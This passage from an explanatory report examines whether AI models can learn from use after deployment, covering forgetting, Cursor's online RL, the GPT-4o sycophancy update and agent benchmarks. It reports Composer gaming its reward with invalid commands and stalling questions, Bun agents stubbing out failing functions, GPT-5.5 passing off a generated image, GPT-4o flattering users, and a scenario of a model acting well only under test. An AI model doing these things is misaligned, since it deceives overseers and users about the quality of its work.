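Here θ is the old weights and θ′ the new ones. The gradient, g, is the direction of change in the weights that would most increase the model's error on the training examples, so a small step in the opposite direction reduces that error. The learning rate, η (eta), sets the size of the step. If the new examples are all chemistry questions, g contains no information about whether the model can still write code, and nothing in the formula protects that ability.

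*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) measured how training on one subject damaged the other abilities of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry questions raised the model's chemistry score from 32.1% to 66.2%, but lowered its average on six tests of other abilities from 65.5% to 53.4%. Its score for following instructions fell from 74.3% to 35.3%.

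Much of that loss was avoidable. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned the same model on chemistry but chose the training settings by testing old abilities as well as chemistry. The model gained 34.6 points in chemistry and lost an average of 1.4 on nine kinds of older ability. Settings chosen for chemistry alone increased the gain by 2.2 points and the average loss by 7.1. The settings differed mainly in learning rate, and smaller steps did less damage. Blending the new weights with the old ones can also help. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), researchers blended eight models they had trained further for medical use with the originals, and all eight scored at least as well as the originals on general tests.

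A developer can control forgetting in a planned training run, but this is harder in a model that changes all day, because measurements taken during training may not reveal the forgetting. Joshi and colleagues looked at signs such as how far the weights had moved, and found none that separated the harmful runs from the harmless ones. A developer therefore has to test old abilities after each update. In the study, three well-chosen tests picked the same settings as all nine, which reduces the testing needed, but a developer can still miss the loss of an ability that no test covers. A version with 14 billion weights showed the same pattern, but the leading models are much larger, so the exact losses may not carry over.

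### When a correction is wrong, private or local

The correction about April would be wrong for most other companies. Other corrections are simply wrong, and some contain information the user wouldn't want to share. If the finance user had added that the company was about to sell a subsidiary, a shared model trained on the message might reveal the sale to a competitor.

A single message can mix these categories of feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) gives the example of a message that corrects a fact, points out a length limit, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem. The paper's method trains the correction and the length limit into the model's default behaviour. A second component decides case by case whether something like the kitchen analogy would help, and the poem request has no effect. A model sorts the feedback, so some of it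 can be misclassified. April would be hard to classify, because every correct answer for this company depends on it, but it would be a bad default for everyone else.

Separate weights for each customer would avoid this conflict, and storing them need not cost much. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer freezes the shared weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter adds:

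2 × 4,096 × 16 ≈ 131,000 numbers

That is about 0.8% of the block's 16.8 million. Transformer reports that an adapter takes about as much storage as a short phone video, and that Google already lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. But the customer has to assemble the training material and start the job, so an ordinary correction in a chat does not change the model.

Running and testing the adapters is harder. Providers save money by processing many customers' requests together with the same weights, and personal adapters complicate that. Updating adapters weekly for ten thousand customers would also create ten thousand new versions to test each week. When the provider replaces the shared model, it has to retrain the adapters because they were adjustments to the old weights. *WASP* (2026) proposes avoiding some of this work by skipping the update when a user's new messages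 still fit that user's adapter.

### How little one correction contains

A thumbs-down carries at most one bit of information, and it may refer to any part of a reply hundreds of words long. A written correction contains more, but training a model on the correction doesn't necessarily teach it what the correction implies.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026) with invented facts, such as a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained small models repeatedly on the same statement. Afterwards, the models could often state the fact but not use it. Asked whether a container made of this metal could hold liquid nitrogen, a model might reply that the metal melts in the cold without concluding that the container would melt. The share of answers that contained the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than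 the share that were correct.

Training on 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, cut this gap to 3 or 4 points. Another model wrote the examples, so a developer could automate that step. But that model has to work out what the correction implies, for example that the third quarter of a financial year starting in April runs from October to December. If the user was wrong about April, all 24 examples would repeat the error.

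### Tay and the GPT-4o update

Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and other offensive messages. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologized on the company's blog and blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a weakness in Tay. Neowin, a technology news site, reported that users could tell Tay to repeat their words, so some of the worst messages involved no learning. Lee didn't explain in the post how Tay learned, so the case is weak evidence about updating weights, but it is better evidence that a company can't assume its users are sincere.

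Training on user feedback may make a model worse even when nobody is attacking it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, had together weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. The ratings were only one possible cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

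The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

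The trial with users was a poor check on the ratings because both largely measured whether people liked the responses. If people rate flattery highly, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone might give a thumbs-up to a response that calls quitting a job brave, then regret quitting a month later.

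### Testing a model that keeps changing

Outside safety testers currently examine the same fixed model that users then get. If the weights change with use, the test results are for a model that nobody uses any more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Over the next six months, users object to its refusals, often explaining that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. An assistant that learns from user satisfaction would gradually learn to comply, even though nobody set out to corrupt it. Its safety training has no special protection, because it is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

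Constant retesting might not solve this, because the model could learn from the tests too and end up behaving well only when a conversation looks like a test. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, similarly worries that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" once models learn after release.

The objection also applies to notes, which can change an agent's behaviour after it has been tested. But Zhou and colleagues argue that changes made deeper in a coding agent can influence more of its decisions and are harder to trace or reverse.

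Developers can instead update in batches. They collect feedback, train a candidate, test it, and release it only if it passes, keeping the old weights in case something goes wrong. In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI did restore the old model within days, but the tests had missed the fault. Restoring old weights also discards everything else the model learned from that batch. Larger batches give the developer more evidence, but users wait longer for their corrections to take effect.

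Batching updates helps outside testers less when the batches are frequent. A developer that released a version every five hours would release about 1,750 a year, far more than a government institute could examine in depth. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift before it must be retested, logging what it learns, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that hold its safety training. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

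### Cursor's models

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains it on these decisions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and making no suggestion scores 0. If p is the probability that the user will accept, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

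0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and for further edits elsewhere in the code.

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so it has plenty of training examples. Its training method needs users' reactions to the current version, because data from an older version shows how they responded to different behaviour. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but much narrower than learning to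 program better.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, its model for agents, which does longer jobs. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the model's weights and tests the result. If the tests show no serious loss in performance, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In trials with users, this training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13% and cut delays by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error and doesn't say how many cycles these improvements took.

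Composer also learned to exploit the reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid tool command. Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad results. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward again.

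Even an accurate measure can reward the wrong thing. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company also began optimising for how much accepted text stays in the code.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model serving real users can't get away with cheating for long, because the users are trying to get work done and will object. This seems right for broken commands but is less convincing for faults that users like, as GPT-4o's first testers showed.

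All this training improves one shared model. If a team of ten sends Tab 10,000 requests a day, it accounts for one in 40,000 of Tab's requests. If the team has an unusual convention that other users reject, the training will favour the other users. Khurram Javed was describing this problem when he said he didn't want to fight 100,000 people over what his copy learned. In March, Cursor was still only exploring how to tailor Composer to particular organisations. A company that used Composer for six months would probably get a better agent, but so would its competitors, and the agent would still lack information specific to the company, such as why an odd line in its code has to stay.

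### Learning from smaller amounts of experience

Several methods from 2026 are meant to train lessons into the weights with less data and less damage to the model. Shenfeld's method, self-distillation, relies on the model's ability to use what is in its context. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a question and an expert's answer. Another copy, the student, receives only the question and writes its own answer. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The teacher's answers are closer than the expert's to what the model would have written anyway, so the training changes less of the model's behaviour.

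On the chemistry questions, self-distillation raised the model's score from 32.1% to 70.2%, while its average on older abilities fell by only one point. It may be less special than that suggests, because carefully tuned fine-tuning did almost as well when Joshi and colleagues compared the two. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Subject and method | Gain on the new subject | Loss on older abilities |
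|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry, self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| US bar exam, ordinary fine-tuning | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| US bar exam, self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Self-distillation had a clear advantage only on the bar exam. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and needs an expert's answer to every training question, which users rarely supply.

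Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message instead. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method scores each token of the original answer by how much the complaint changes its probability:

A = log(probability with the complaint in the context ÷ probability without it)

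If the complaint lowers the probability of an unwanted word from 0.8 to 0.2, then A = log(0.25) ≈ −1.4, and training makes that word less likely even when no complaint is present. After training on 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3-8B improved slightly on a test of following instructions, from 83.9% to 85.0%. The formula does not distinguish sincere complaints from hostile ones, so the method could be vulnerable to the kind of attack that Microsoft blamed for Tay's failure.

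Fourteen thousand conversations is also far more than most workplaces could supply. O'Neill's experiment comes closer to a series of individual corrections, because the researchers trained a small model on 20 invented facts one at a time. They then asked about the first 19:

| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about the first 19 |
|---|---|
| The same statement, repeated | 1% |
| Self-distillation, two versions | 27% and 31% |
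| Fine-tuning on 24 varied examples | 46% |

The untrained model answered 91% of the questions correctly when given the relevant fact in its context, though the marking was more generous. Most of the facts contradicted common knowledge, which probably made them harder to learn than the start of a financial year. But even with the varied examples, the model's score on a general test fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

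The model had not entirely lost the old facts. When it could no longer use facts it had learned from repeated statements, it still gave those statements a much higher probability than before training, but 69% of its wrong answers included something from a fact it had learned later. The later training affected how well the model retained a fact more than the way it had first learned that fact did. It kept far more of the earlier facts when the later ones were taught with varied examples.

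Self-distillation did much better in Shenfeld and colleagues' own test of new facts, which used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. The trained model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 91% for a model that had the right article in its context. One reason may be that this teacher saw a worked answer as well as the article. Without the worked answers, the score fell to 75%. The training questions and answers also contained about five times as much text as the articles, which is much more material than a correction would usually provide.

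These methods are still some way from use in a product that learns from each customer. The models in these experiments had 3 to 14 billion weights, and O'Neill's stream contained 20 facts, about as many as a new employee might hear in a first week. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that routine weight updates will be adopted first in high-volume, valuable work with clear feedback, such as Cursor's. For a fact such as the start of the financial year, a note is cheaper, easier to correct and, on current evidence, more reliable. Weight updates may be more useful for skills that notes can't convey, but neither Shenfeld's team nor O'Neill's trained a model on months of one employer's corrections.

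## Does progress between model releases make up for the lack of learning on the job?

New releases largely make up for models' failure to learn on the job when the work comes with everything needed to do it, but they help much less when it depends on things only one firm knows. In just over a year, the best agent's success rate on a test of real freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. Few employees improve that much in a year.

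### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. The projects include 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and input files and has to produce the finished work.

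Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's. The agent's work passes if most of them think it meets the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost all the work failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time. Agreement matters more now that agents pass more often, and the researchers expected it to drop as the work became more complex.

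The best agent in October 2025, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that rise may come from a better harness, which gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, a graphics processor when they needed one, and a second agent that criticised each draft. The latest jump is harder to attribute to the harness. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives pass rates of 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

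These projects require almost no knowledge of the client. In one, the agent has to redesign an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, using a photo and a table of measurements. The professional who did each project supplied the brief and files, and the researchers asked for anything that was missing. They excluded work that involves talking to the client or working in a team. The evaluators judge the results as a "reasonable client" would, so an agent isn't marked down for not knowing the actual client's tastes.

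Lack of local knowledge therefore can't explain many of the remaining failures. In the first round of tests, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. A better model can fix all of these without learning anything about a particular client.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program for running software written in JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how up to 64 copies of Claude worked on it at once for 11 days while he supervised. The old program had 535,496 lines. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers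 who knew the code well would have needed a year. (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner.)

An engineer new to Bun would normally have to find out what each part does and what might depend on it. The agents could skip most of this because the old code specified the behaviour they had to reproduce, file by file. Bun's tests, which make over a million checks, are also written in TypeScript, so they could run against either version and expose any difference they covered. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, calls this a crucial factor in the port.

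Sumner, who had written the first version of Bun, supplied much of the rest. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the old code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. Gergely Orosz concludes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a similar project would need an engineer who knows the codebase very well and an extremely robust set of tests.

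The agents still needed correcting, but Sumner could correct all of them at once by changing their shared instructions. Early on, they ran version-control commands that interfered with each other's work, so he forbade those commands in the instructions. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Written instructions were enough here because the project was short and someone was watching the agents' work.

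The port also required few design decisions, since Sumner wanted the new code to match the old code closely. Naur's group B had a harder job because it had to extend the compiler. The port still introduced 19 known faults that the tests had missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, and avoiding such faults takes general programming skill rather than knowledge of Bun.

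### Are users correcting agents less?

Records of everyday coding also show improvement, though it is harder to attribute to the models. Baumann and colleagues found that 44.3% of the code agents wrote reached developers' commits in the April 2026 release of SWE-chat, and 59.4% in the September release. The number of repositories more than tripled between releases, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the figures describe different groups of users and tools.

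Developers may also be checking less. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50%. In those sessions, 65% of the agent's code survived, compared with 56% when the developer wrote some of it too. Even a complete switch from shared work to agent-written code would therefore raise the survival rate by only nine points. It rose by 15, so something else must have contributed, quite possibly better models. But code that survives isn't necessarily good. Per thousand lines, commits written almost entirely by agents introduced almost four times as many security weaknesses as commits written entirely by people.

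Tang and colleagues found that developers' objections fell by about 12 per 100 messages between February 2025 and April 2026, on a straight-line fit. Again, the tools changed, with more command-line sessions in the later data. Developers objected about 5 times per 100 messages when they used agents on the command line and 13 times when they used them in a code editor, so a complete switch from editors to the command line would account for about 8 of the 12.

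Faulty code and wrong diagnoses also made up a smaller share of the objections over time, while broken constraints made up a larger one, both in editors and on the command line. Broken constraints could still have become less frequent. If objections fell from 10 to 5 per 100 messages while the share about constraints rose from 30% to 45%, objections about constraints would fall from three to about two per 100 messages. The shift suggests that new releases improve some things faster than others. Tang and colleagues think that training may favour correct code over obedience to a developer's own rules because tests can measure correctness, while obedience is harder to measure.

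In SWE-chat, the rate at which users pushed back stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026. It should have fallen if better models were reducing the need for correction. Users may have responded to better models by giving them harder work, which would hide an improvement. Many corrections may also concern things the model had no way of knowing, in which case a better model would need them just as often. Agents rarely ask for such information. In Claude Code, they asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

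Correcting a model takes people's time even when its mistakes do no other harm. In 90.5% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the only harm was extra work for the developer and lost trust. Neither this study nor the one by Baumann and colleagues measures that work in hours. Baumann and colleagues count the characters in users' prompts, which leaves out the time users spend planning their instructions and reading the results.

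### What a new release doesn't bring

When a developer replaces a model with a more capable one, the new model still has no information about a particular company's financial year. A user who corrected the old model in conversation has to correct the new one too.

A more capable model can make up for some of the missing information. It might look through the company's accounts before adding up the first quarter, and see that the financial year starts in April. This may be partly why AI no longer seems to slow down the experienced developers in METR's trials. But a model can do this only if the information is somewhere it can look.

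In two of the earlier tests, a better model did not make up for missing experience. In the radio task, better models had almost no advantage without the earlier scans. In the text games, GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, had a complete record of its earlier games and scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models from 2026, which had no record.

However, the designers of those tests hid information on purpose, which favours experience. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that every brief was complete, so their index favours new releases. Ordinary jobs fall between the two. Whether new releases make up for the lack of learning on a particular job depends on how much of the information it requires is already in the files.

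Notes can carry local knowledge from one release to the next, but they may need editing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes advice that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable and that users should consider removing some of them. A team's notes tend to mix facts about the team with workarounds for an old model's weaknesses. The new model still needs to know when the financial year starts, but a reminder to check every sum twice may only slow it down. Someone has to decide which lines to keep.

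### Which kinds of work the gap affects

The size of a job is a poor guide to whether learning on the job matters. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on the freelance projects that took professionals longer. Porting Bun was a huge job, but it was self-contained. Choosing a clip for a podcast takes minutes but may depend on years of watching how the audience reacts.

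Explaining a task to an agent is also more worthwhile when the job is large. Sumner's three hours of preparation were small compared with a year of work for three engineers. But if explaining a ten-minute task takes ten minutes, the agent saves no time, however capable it is. The biologist in Patel's story might do a hundred such tasks in a day, and an employee would need most of the explanations only once.

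Agents also need less help when a test can check their work, because they can try, fail and try again on their own, as they did with Bun. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Orosz quotes, thinks Fable is at its best on "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions". Work that a person has to judge takes up someone's time on every task.

Using another model as the judge doesn't yet solve this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until it passed about as much of the earlier models' work as people had. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its crude 3D model, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D model.

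The table gives an example of each combination.

| | A test can check the result | People have to judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| The files contain what the worker needs | Translating Bun into Rust | Redesigning a ring from a photo and measurements |
| The work depends on earlier experience | Finding radio transmitters that are sometimes silent | Choosing clips for a podcast's regular audience |

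For work like the Bun port, new releases make learning on the job almost unnecessary. They are also reducing the need for it on the ring, although someone still has to look at the ring. On the radio task, a better model helps little, but a good set of records helps a lot, and the score shows whether the records are working. The lack of learning probably does the most harm on the podcast clips, because the audience's taste isn't recorded in any file, a note can describe it only roughly, and no test can show whether the agent has understood it.

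Most jobs require both general skills and knowledge of the particular workplace. For example, a new release should make fewer arithmetic mistakes in the quarterly report and may find the start of the financial year by itself. But it can't work out that the finance director wants last spring's one-off sale left out of the comparison if she mentioned it only once, in a meeting. An employee who was there would leave it out of the next report without being reminded.
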